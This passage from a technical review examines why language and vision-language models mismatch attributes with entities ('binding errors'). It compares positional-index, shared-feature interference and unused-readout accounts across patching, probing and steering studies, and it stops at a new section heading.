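Real documents rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that mention no new entities, like "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between one group and the next. The mixture of mechanisms in Gemma-2-2B stayed much the same until the input was about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism lost influence, the positional mechanism gained a little, and the errors spread more widely around the positional index. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and was stronger in the second half.

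The researchers suggest this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long input less reliably than information from the beginning or end. As the lexical signal fades, the model depends more on an index that is also becoming less precise. In the worked example, this corresponds to moving from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

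The explanation is plausible but only partly matches the results. After heavy padding, the weak region covered most of the first half of the list, not the middle. The experiment also measured the behavior of patched runs, so it does not show that unpatched recall got worse in the same places.

### Evidence from other methods and models

In the original experiments, the researchers plotted results by place in the list and saw that retrieval by position explained the results at the ends. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used a search procedure to find where this explanation holds. They gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten groups and tested the hypothesis that it retrieves by position alone. For each pair of prompts, they patched activations in both directions and checked whether both answers matched the hypothesis's predictions. Only 24% of pairs passed. The procedure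 then found a large set of prompts in which almost every pair passed. These were mainly questions about the first three groups and the last one, while the excluded prompts were mainly about groups four to nine.

A simple rule based on the group's number selected new prompts on which the hypothesis held 90% of the time. A classifier that used features of the model's activations reached 98%. An item's position therefore predicts much of where the index fails, but prompts also differ in ways that position does not capture. One of the senior authors, Atticus Geiger, also worked on the original study, which used the same model and task, so this is more a check by a different method than an independent replication. Li and colleagues used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

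Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the same signals inside attention heads. Their method compares the queries and keys of matching and non-matching items and isolates the directions responsible for the difference. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on lists of nine objects and boxes, and found one set of directions for an item's order and another for its identity. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect.

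The order signal usually occupied only two or three dimensions, compared with nine or ten for identity. That would make it hard to keep 20 places apart, which might be one reason for the blur, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. They also show an example without any patching, in which the order component gave part of its score to one wrong box and the identity component gave part to another. So a signal can point to the wrong item in a normal run, but one example is not enough to tell how often this changes an answer.

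Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the largest replication, *Shifting Mechanisms*, on 22 models and 29 combinations of task and question. They applied the three-way patching test to lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of the models use the standard design, which applies position information the same way in every attention layer. In all thirteen, position controlled more answers than either of the other mechanisms. Its share ranged from 22.5% in Qwen3-1.7B to 46% in Qwen2.5-72B. The other nine models, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the position information between layers or leave it out of some. The lexical or reflexive mechanism controlled the most answers in each of these, and position controlled as little as 13%.

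Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only models with the standard design. If an imprecise positional index causes binding errors, models that rely less on the index should make fewer of them, unless their other mechanisms cause errors too.

### Do natural errors follow the same pattern?

Patched runs show what a model does when its three signals point to different items. In ordinary use the signals usually point to the same item, and Gemma-2-2B then answers about 98% of the questions correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that this agreement is what matters by designing patches in which position pointed to the same item as one of the other signals, and the model consistently gave that item. With the invented weights from the worked example, a patch that sends the lexical signal to group 4 and the reflexive signal to group 16 leaves group 10 with a probability of only 19%. The positional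 signal is no vaguer than before, but the other two signals no longer correct it.

A more general worry about this kind of experiment is that common interventions often push activations outside the range that a model produces by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases it activates otherwise dormant pathways, and the model behaves as the hypothesis predicts for a reason that never applies in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which successful interventions are of this kind. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied vectors from real runs, but no ordinary prompt creates a last token that refers to one person while the question names another.

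Imprecise retrieval by position can therefore cause natural errors only if the lexical and reflexive signals also fail or weaken. In another experiment, the researchers changed the second prompt so that the person or item it referred to did not exist in the first. The lexical and reflexive signals then had nothing to match, so Gemma-2-2B relied on position, and its answers scattered around the index. The researchers did not establish how often these two more precise signals fail in unaltered prompts.

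The equation predicts how natural errors will be distributed, but not when they will happen. If all three signals point to the right group, the lexical and reflexive terms raise only that group's probability and leave the proportions among the wrong answers unchanged. In the worked example, groups 9 and 11 account for 47% of all errors with or without those terms. If errors were spread evenly over the 19 wrong groups, these two would account for 11%. The 47% depends on the invented weights, but any blur of this shape should produce more near misses than chance.

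Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, checked this on unpatched trials. Their task was like the eight-pair one described earlier, in which each noun has its own action word, but with 256 tokens of filler before the question. An item's position in the list helped to predict whether the model would fail. Across seven models, predictions from position alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success, and 0.5 is chance level. But when the models failed, they answered with an adjacent item no more often than chance, and in some cases less often.

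This is the most direct test of the positional account so far, and the result goes against its most specific prediction. It does not refute the account, because the conditions were different. Recall in these trials was best at the start of the list and did not recover at the end, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a strong positional signal at both ends. Ravulapalli and Chadha think the filler may have removed the advantage of the last items, but they did not test this. They also compared their errors only with the positional part of the theory, not the full equation. Still, their result indicates that an item's place in the list can affect how likely an error is without determining which wrong item the model gives.

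Near misses do occur in other unpatched tasks. *TimeStampEval* (2025) asked models to locate items in long transcripts. When the question came after the transcript, the smallest models often missed completely, medium-sized ones were often off by one, and the largest tended to be exactly right. When the question came first, off-by-one errors were rare. The improvement with model size looks like an index becoming more precise, but locating an item in a transcript is a different task from matching an attribute to an entity.

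Relying less on position does not remove binding errors either. Enouen and Galhotra compared small models with 665 million parameters that differed only in their attention design. In one, half the layers attended only to nearby tokens, and the other half attended to the whole input without position information. Compared with the standard design, this lowered the share of answers that position controlled from 17.6% to 10.0%. It also lowered the accuracy of probes that read an item's place from the activations, from 94.8% to 82.7%.

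The researchers then hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a four-word key, and asked the models for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the standard model found the right number 97.0% of the time and the redesigned one 88.2%. When all the keys shared two words, these rates fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. When versions of the redesigned model trained on longer inputs gave a wrong answer, it was another key's number between 82% and 94% of the time.

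These are binding errors in normal runs, and they became more common as the keys became more alike. A third design complicates the comparison. Its layers also alternated between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole input, but all of them received position information. It relied on position about as much as the standard model and still did worse on this test, although around half of its errors in the longer-input version gave none of the four numbers. The standard model also made more errors as the keys shared more words, so an item's similarity to its competitors affects accuracy even in a model with a nearly readable index of positions.

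## The view that errors come from objects that share features

In the test that paired numbers with four-word keys, models gave the wrong number more often when the keys had words in common. Under a second account of binding errors, this pattern is general because models represent similar objects with the same parts, which makes the objects interfere with one another when a model processes them together. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models and from research teams that share members. For example, Taylor Webb is an author of both the original theory and the three main experimental studies.

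### Why reusable codes interfere

The theory comes from *No Coincidence, George*, a 2021 draft by Frankland, Webb and Cohen about the limits of human thought. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people can handle only about seven items at once in several quite different tasks, and decided that the similarity was a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues argue that these limits result from representing things with reusable parts, which also lets people make sense of combinations they have never met.

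An example with four coloured shapes shows how the interference arises. Suppose that in a compositional code, two objects get half a point of similarity if they share a colour and half a point if they share a shape.

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue square | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
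| Blue circle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a system checks for a red square by scoring how closely each object in a picture matches one, then adding the scores. A picture of a red square and a blue circle scores 1 + 0 = 1. A picture of a red circle and a blue square contains no red square, but each object has one of the two features, so the picture scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The system therefore can't tell the two pictures apart.

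Under a conjunctive code, each object would have a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other three, so the totals would be 1 and 0. But the system could not apply anything it had learned about red squares to red circles, because that generalisation depends on the same 0.5 similarity that causes the confusion.

In this example, interference depends on which objects are in the picture as well as how many there are. Fifty blue circles add nothing to the total for a red square, while fifty red circles add 25.

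To estimate how severe the limit is, Frankland and colleagues use a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns in the connections between its units. A network of 256 two-state units has about 10^77 possible states, but they estimate it can keep only about 16 patterns distinct at a time. That number is specific to this kind of network, so it doesn't show how many objects a transformer can handle.

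In a longer version of the draft, Frankland, Webb and colleagues say the interference can be avoided by processing items one at a time, or by practising a combination until it has its own code, as when someone remembers a string of digits as a familiar date. They suggest that language models also develop dedicated codes for combinations that are common in training and assemble rare ones from parts. If so, models should make fewer binding errors with familiar combinations than with arbitrary ones. Most experiments that test this account use arbitrary coloured shapes, which should make errors more likely.

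### Shared features and the number of objects

Campbell and colleagues tested the theory in 2024 with experiments designed to separate the effect of shared features from that of crowded pictures. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all since replaced by newer models, so the scores are now of historical interest.

In two search tasks, adding objects lowered the models' accuracy only when the answer depended on binding. In the first, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among as many as 50 red ones, and they were right every time. This doesn't require binding, because the models only have to detect green. In the second, they had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. This task requires binding because red, green, L and T are usually all present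 whether or not there is a green L.

The researchers then asked the models to list every object in pictures of 8 to 15 objects. They measured the potential for interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up which color goes with which shape might report a yellow X. Errors rose with the number of triplets and with the number of objects. Four text-to-image models showed the same effect of triplets when human judges checked their pictures against the descriptions.

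This is good evidence that shared features make the task harder, but weaker evidence that the additional errors were binding errors, because the researchers scored each list by the number of changes needed to correct it. Objects the model left out or invented also add to that number.

In the counting tasks, models were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference too, which raises a similar problem. Swapping the colours of two identical red squares produces no error, so miscounting them is not a binding error. The model may instead have failed to represent them as separate objects.

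Giving the models fewer objects per picture also helped. In one task, the researchers showed three pairs of shapes either in a single picture or in three pictures within the same prompt. With separate pictures, GPT-4v's accuracy at naming all the features rose from 85% to 100%, and GPT-4o's accuracy at describing how the objects in a pair were related rose from 88% to 98%. All six objects were in the prompt either way, so the difficulty seems to come from having them in the same picture. Because each separate picture held only two objects, this result doesn't show whether the errors came from shared features or from crowding.

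### Is the code compositional?

Campbell and colleagues could not inspect the activations of commercial systems, so they inferred from the errors that the models use compositional codes. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined the code directly in open models. A vision-language model divides a picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector. The language part of the model then processes these vectors along with the text.

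The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures that each contained one of four letters in one of four colours. For each of the 16 combinations, they averaged the vectors at the letter's location over 81 positions in the picture. They calculated how similar the 16 averages were and compared these similarities with two ideal patterns. The correlation was 0.93 with the compositional pattern, which is a larger version of the table of coloured shapes, and 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern.

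A purely compositional code would also produce the correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so that number is not evidence that the code is partly conjunctive. Both ideal patterns give every combination a similarity of 1 with itself, and they correlate with each other at 0.63 over all 256 entries of the 16-by-16 table. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is therefore about as clear as it could be. The compositional pattern also fit better than the conjunctive one in the other two models, though less closely: 0.83 against 0.56 in LLaVA-1.5, and 0.62 against 0.46 in Gemma 3.

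Pictures of one object can show how a model represents that object, but not how other objects interfere with it. To study interference, Haputhanthri and colleagues used pictures of 50 objects: one target and roughly equal numbers of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither. Qwen2.5-VL attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. The theory predicts this, but any sensible search would also check the closest matches, so the attention pattern alone does not show that the model mistakes them for the target.

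### Location as an index

If objects share features, a model needs something other than the features themselves to track which ones belong to which object. In text, the tags and order numbers described earlier seem to do this. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's location in the picture for the same purpose.

The model received a picture of several objects with a caption that described all but one of them, and had to complete the caption. In layers 19–20, the activations at the end of the caption varied mainly with the position of the omitted object. In layers 23–27, they varied mainly with its colour and shape. The model apparently locates the object before it retrieves those features.

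Patching supported this order. The researchers took a picture of two objects and a second picture with the two objects swapped. They copied the output of individual attention heads from the second run into the first. If a head carries the missing object's location, the copied output should direct the model to the wrong place and make it more likely to name the object that the caption has already described. Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18–21. A similar test, which changed the missing object but not its location, identified heads in layers 21–27 that retrieve its colour.

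Assouel and colleagues also adapted Feng and Steinhardt's tag swap to pictures, applying it to the attention keys at two locations. In the layers that retrieve features, this made the model report the wrong object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the locations, so changing the location index was enough to cause a binding error.

To find out whether the index also fails in normal runs, the researchers compared pictures in which many objects shared features with pictures in which the features were more distinct. Information about location was weaker when objects shared features. To try to repair it, they replaced the activations at the last token in layer 18 with an average from the pictures with distinct features in which the missing object was in the same place.

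| Objects in the picture | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This is stronger evidence about natural errors than most patching results, because the researchers corrected mistakes the model made on its own. However, the replacement activations always indicated the correct location, so they would have helped whether the original signal was too faint to use or clearly indicated the wrong object. Either the repair was incomplete or the other half of the loss has another cause.

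Assouel and colleagues leave open why shared features weaken the index, but the reason may lie in an earlier stage of the same model. Around layers 5–15, the model seems to locate each object mentioned in the caption by matching its description to the picture, which would identify the objects it can skip. A description such as "red square" partly matches a red circle elsewhere, so this lookup could return a mixture of the two locations. The feature-sharing and positional accounts would then describe two stages of one failure, in which shared features weaken the index and the weakened index leads to the wrong object. Nobody has yet shown this in a single experiment.

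### Looking at one object at a time

People seem to avoid binding errors by attending to objects one after another. If models make these errors because they handle several objects at once, the same strategy should help them. Some vision-language models do something like it by "pointing", or writing the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied how this works in Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point.

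As Molmo counted objects in photographs, its attention moved from one object to the next, although its training had rewarded only the coordinates it wrote. The centre of its attention was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. This effect was also strongest in layer 19. They call the responsible attention heads "search heads" and found similar ones in Qwen2.5-VL. Disabling a few of them substantially reduced that model's accuracy, while disabling random heads did not.

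Molmo also seems to keep track of its progress. When the researchers gave it the attention pattern of an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they gave it the pattern of an earlier object, it did not go back and recount everything.

The researchers next trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to find a target in pictures of 50 objects. One version answered directly, while the other first pointed to each object and named its shape and colour. No training picture had more than one target, and both versions became nearly perfect at the task. When the researchers added more targets, only the pointing version stayed accurate. More targets should have made the task easier, so the direct version had evidently not learned to search for the target.

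For the counting task, both versions trained on pictures of up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version still counted well. Pointing also helped with larger numbers in photographs, although both versions struggled there even with the numbers they had trained on.

Giving coordinates immediately before each object's description worked better than writing a row of dots before the answer, describing the objects without coordinates, or giving the coordinates after each description. The benefit therefore does not come only from writing more before answering. The result also fits the order that Assouel and colleagues found inside Qwen2-VL, where location comes first and features second.

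Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their tests measured how often the models were right, not what kinds of mistakes they made. A simpler explanation than misbinding for the 0% in counting is that a model trained only on answers up to ten may never give a higher one. The researchers attribute the direct version's failures to shortcuts it learned from the training data. Their more direct evidence on interference is that the pointing version attended much less to distractors and more to the target. Pointing clearly helps models generalise on tasks that require binding, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from fewer swapped features.

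The training used computer-generated examples that included the location of every object, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for a wide range of tasks.

### How much of the pairing survives in the model

The interference account leaves open whether a model loses the pairings when it first encodes a picture or only later, when it has to use them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, devised a way to measure how much information about pairings a representation contains. Let *F* be the list of features in a picture, *O* the list of objects, and *Z* the model's representation. The mutual information I(*O*; *Z*) is the number of bits that *Z* provides about *O*. Binding information beyond features is then

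I(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = I(*O*; *Z*) − I(*F*; *Z*).

The subtraction works because the objects determine the features, so any information *Z* contains about the features is also information about the objects.

For example, suppose a picture is equally likely to show any of these four pairs:

- a red square and a blue circle
- a red circle and a blue square
- a green square and a yellow circle
- a green circle and a yellow square

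Identifying the picture takes two bits, one for which two colours are present and one for which colour goes with which shape.

| What the representation retains | I(*O*; *Z*) | I(*F*; *Z*) | Binding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The features only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The features and their pairing | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a vision model that produces one vector, called a spatial token, for each patch of a picture and one summary token for the whole picture. Their pictures contained 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Identifying the objects took 39.9 bits. The features accounted for 7.0 of these, leaving 32.9 bits of binding information. The researchers trained probes to recover as much of it as possible.

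| Part of the model | All information about objects | Binding information beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Spatial tokens | 92.2% | 94.1% |

In the four-picture example, a representation with 42.4% of the one bit of binding information could still be enough to choose the right pairing about 86% of the time, so the figure does not mean that the summary token gets most pairings wrong.

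A linear probe, the simplest kind, recovered only 0.8% of the binding information in the summary token. A probe that could multiply signals together recovered 37.9%, and a deep neural network recovered 42.4%. With a linear probe alone, the summary token would have seemed to contain almost no record of the pairings.

The spatial tokens therefore contain nearly all the pairings, while the summary token is missing more than half of the binding information. This suggests that the loss happens at pooling, when the model compresses the picture into one vector. Systems that match pictures to captions often rely on such a vector. Vision-language models that answer questions usually pass all the spatial tokens to their language part, so if their encoders resemble DINOv2, the pairings reach the language part almost intact. Their binding errors would then have to arise later, when the model searches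 for an object or reads out its features.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the interference account, in which a compositional code loses the pairings from the start, but it is compatible with a version in which interference arises during search. Most patches show part of only one object, so the model records that object's colour and shape in the same place and need not mix them with another object's. The features of different objects become easy to confuse when the model compares a description with many patches at once, as in the example of the two half matches.

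Even so, Huang and colleagues did not test whether a model's later layers use this information, and they measured the spatial tokens of only one model this way. In other tests, they combined the summary token with an average of the spatial tokens. The share of binding information fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as objects hid more of one another, and another model, CLIP, retained a smaller share as the number of possible colours and shapes grew.

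### Training on near misses

If errors come from confusing similar combinations, training a model to reject the wrong ones might reduce them. Researchers do this with hard negatives, wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". Chodavarapu (2026) tested the method on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* The training questions covered spatial relations, colours, counting and part-whole relations.

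On a separate benchmark of spatial relations, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 62.8% to 85.9% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 63.8% to 69.8% in Idefics2. These figures average over both orders of the answer options, because some models favoured one position. Counting accuracy on the same benchmark did not improve reliably in any model, and in LLaVA-1.5 it fell from 53.3% to 48.2%. On questions about the colour of a named object, which are the closest to the binding errors in the other experiments, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 73.3% to 72.4% and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%.

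The training therefore taught the models something about spatial relations but not a general ability to bind. When Chodavarapu left the spatial questions out of the training, the gains on the spatial benchmark shrank to 0.0, 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points. The hard negatives may also have contributed little. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on Chodavarapu's own test when trained on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% with the full method. It also improved more when given a plain grey image instead of the picture, which suggests that it had learned partly from the wording of the questions.

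The errors the models made before this training provide modest support for the account. Each colour question had two wrong options, usually the colour of another object in the picture and an unrelated colour. Across the three models, 61 of 92 errors named the other object's colour. When a grey image replaced the picture, 91 of 180 errors did, about what guessing would produce. So when the models erred, seeing the picture made them more likely to choose another object's colour. The support is only modest because all three models answered the same questions and the preference was statistically significant only in LLaVA-NeXT.

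With one wording of the prompt, Idefics2 named the opposite direction in 64% of its spatial errors when given the picture, and in 66% when given only a grey image. Expectations from language can evidently produce the same pattern without any objects to confuse, so not every near miss should be treated as misbinding.

Chodavarapu also tested whether failures on these questions correlate with reports of objects that are not in the picture. Across 200 pictures, the correlation was about −0.05. The measure was noisy because each picture had only a few questions, but the result provides no evidence that the two kinds of error share a cause.

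## The view that the correct pair is represented but not used

A system can keep a pairing, as DINOv2 largely does in its spatial tokens, and still give a wrong answer. According to a third account of binding errors, a language model's activations often contain the correct pair when the question ends, but the answer does not depend on it. Many apparent binding failures would then be failures of readout. If so, a probe should recover the correct pair on trials that the model gets wrong, and a change late in the computation should correct the answer.

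### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding IDs, the tags that link names to attributes, in an early demonstration that a model can represent the correct pair but still give a wrong answer. They gave Tulu-2-13B short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Ordinary probes detected the names and attributes at individual tokens. To work out which attribute went with which name, they needed the part of the activations that holds the binding IDs.

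They found it by erasing the tags and looking for ways to restore them. First they moved the two entities' tags to their midpoint, and did the same for the attributes, so the model could only guess. Then they made small changes *x* to the entities and *y* to the attributes. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the model's average probability of the right answer, then *F*(0, 0) = 0.5, and the second derivatives

*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

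are large for pairs of directions that together make an entity match its attribute. Fifty of the 5,120 possible directions were enough to swap the bindings of any two people in a text about three. To decode a text, the method gives each attribute to the name that matches it best along these directions.

In two tests, the decoded pairs stayed accurate while the model's answers got worse. The researchers instructed the model to always answer the opposite in one test, and trained a version of it to answer wrongly in Spanish for the other. These tests provide little evidence about ordinary errors, because the model was instructed or trained to answer wrongly.

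In a third test, closer to ordinary use, the texts stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model was less accurate when the text went against the stereotype. The decoded pairs showed the same bias, but much less strongly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model binds and how it later answers, so errors that look the same can arise at either stage. They also report that the method may be too noisy for texts about more than two people, and caution against using it to certify that a model is faithful to its input.

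### Probing the errors

Ravulapalli and colleagues checked whether their probe picked the correct word on the trials that each model got wrong in the eight-pair task. Two of the 16 models made too few errors to include. Across the other 14, the probe was right on 32.1% of errors on average, which is 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the eight words in the prompt. The probe uses only the last token of the question, so the model must already have moved information about the correct word from the list to that token.

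The control that changes only the noun in the question supports this reading, averaging 49.6% across all 16 models against the same baseline of 12.5%. This control pools trials the models got right with trials they got wrong, which leaves a small gap in the evidence. In the similar task described earlier, models failed more often at some places in the list than at others. A probe that favoured words from those places would score above 12.5% on the errors without detecting the pairing.

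The margin is easier to interpret as a share of errors. Suppose that on each error the probe either reads the correct pair or picks one of the eight words at random. If *s* is the share of errors on which it reads the pair, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/8 = 0.321,

which gives *s* = 22%. For the median model, where the probe was right on 29% of errors, *s* is 19%. So in a typical model about four errors in five show no sign of an unused pair. The average also hides a wide spread. In four models the probe was right on more than half of the errors, with a maximum of 65% in OPT-1.3B, while in the other ten it was right on between 8% and 34%.

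These shares may be too low, because the probe was trained on only 400 trials, or about 16 for each of the 25 possible words. Models that did better on the task also tended to have a larger share of errors with a readable pair. In an easier version with four pairs and no filler, the probe was right on 47% to 80% of errors across eight models, against a baseline of 25%. By the same calculation, the correct pair was readable in 30% to 73% of those errors. A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reports that a probe was right on 73% of errors in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

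A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to use the correct pair. If the correct word scores second, just behind another word, a probe might detect it, but the model has still used the pair to some extent. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a probe with everything the model's output already reveals. In the usual setting, where a model writes out its answer, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

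That study also makes a fair comparison by setting a probe against the model's own scores. The model reads an ant's moves on a grid and judges a statement about where the ant ends up. On short paths, the model's scores separated true from false statements at 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and the probe reached 0.70. On long paths, which the model could not follow, the two were nearly equal at 0.54 and 0.58. Ravulapalli and colleagues' figure for errors is based only on the model's first choice, so some of the pairs included may be close runners-up.

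### Steering towards the probe's answer

The researchers also used the probe to change the model's answers. For each action word, they averaged the activations from trials in which that word was correct. When the probe's word differed from the model's, they subtracted the average for the model's word from the average for the probe's word and added a vector in that direction to the last token's activations. The procedure does not use the correct answer. These runs used six pairs, 256 tokens of filler resembling computer code, and 1,200 trials per model, of which 400 were kept for testing.

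| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired when steering to the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 18% |
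| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 100% |

Steering raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. A random change of the same size repaired between 2% and 18% of errors, so the direction of the change matters. Steering also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

The last column helps explain the weak results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering to the correct word repaired nearly every error, but steering to the probe's word repaired less than a third, so the probe was the limiting factor. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering to the correct word repaired only 18%, which suggests that activations at the chosen layer have little effect on the answer. Steering also worked poorly in a separate test on four small models from outside the Pythia family, where steering to the probe's word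 repaired at most 18.9% of errors and steering to the correct word repaired 13.0% to 37.8%.

Steering pushes the model towards the probe's word whatever caused the original error. The gain therefore shows that the probe was often right when the model was wrong, and that steering can change the model's answer. It does not show why the model failed to use the pair. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible reason, that later layers respond less to this direction when the model errs, and found no such drop.

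They also tried writing the probe's pair into the prompt just before the question. Across six models, this raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points, while inserting a pair with a wrong word lowered it in all 18 runs. DeepSeek-Coder improved the most, from 27.9% to 68.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the probe was right on only 13.8% of that model's errors. Restating a pair should help mainly when the probe has chosen the right word. The two sets of runs were separate, and the researchers did not keep records of individual trials for the second, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

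### Failing to answer and answering wrongly

A model can also fail by not giving an answer of the right kind. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from choosing the wrong candidate. In one task, KEY1 and KEY2 have different values, each followed by filler, and the model must return KEY1's value. In another, one key is given three values in turn, and the model must return the first. About 50 words count as candidates. If the model's highest-scoring token is not among them, it has failed to answer. If the token is a wrong candidate, the researchers call this a binding error.

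They define the readout problem in terms of information. If *V* is the correct value, *H* the activations at the end of the prompt and *Y* the model's choice among the candidates, then I(*V*; *H*) is the information available and I(*V*; *Y*) is the information used. Their ratio,

η = I(*V*; *Y*) / I(*V*; *H*),

lies between 0 and 1, and a readout failure is a case in which it is far below 1. In practice the researchers could not measure I(*V*; *H*) directly, so they relied on probes.

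Karim and colleagues report that wrong candidates account for most errors, but this depends heavily on the filler. In their main experiments, the filler contained the competing value 12 more times. They also tested filler that repeated a single unrelated token. The table shows what share of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the two-key task named a wrong candidate.

| Filler tokens after each key | Filler contains the competing value | Filler repeats an unrelated token |
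|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 21% |
| 512 | 98% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 0% |

With unrelated filler, nearly all the errors at longer distances were failures to answer. Hundreds of copies of one token are also unnatural text, and may have led the model to continue the repetition. Still, the comparison shows that the wrong candidates came largely from filler in which the researchers had repeated one of them. A model can choose a word that appears 13 times because it is frequent, without confusing which key it belongs to.

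In the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value on 74% of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong-candidate errors, against about 2% expected from guessing among 50 words. With 512 filler tokens, the probe recovered it on 39%. In the task with three values, it did so on 35% of these errors with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

The 2% baseline is also too low. Ravulapalli and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a probe that detects which values are in the prompt and guesses between them would be right half the time with two values and a third of the time with three. Only the 74% result clearly exceeds that. Even this result has another explanation, because the correct answer in both tasks is always the first value in the prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which value came first, or which one the filler did not repeat, without any information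 about keys. Karim and colleagues do not report a test that keeps the prompt fixed and asks about the other key, so their probe results are much weaker evidence of an unused pair than those of Ravulapalli and colleagues.

Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. But a model that had completely lost the original pair would also benefit from a fresh copy near the question. The result shows that distance or competition caused the failure and that the model can still do the task, but not that the model had kept the pair. The researchers designed two controls, one that inserts an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that inserts the wrong value, but report results for neither.

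Restatement did not always work. On the three-value task with 2,048 filler tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer giving answers of the right kind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even after the restatement the correct word scored lower on average than the best wrong candidate.

To locate the problem, the researchers also patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler. Copying the output of some late attention layers from a successful run into a failed one moved the scores towards the correct value. Copying the output of the last MLP moved them away from it in two of the three models and slightly towards it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers conclude that late MLPs corrupt the binding. But the copied MLP output came from runs in which the model favoured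 the correct value, so the result does not show that MLPs caused the errors in the failed runs.

### Finding an item and using it

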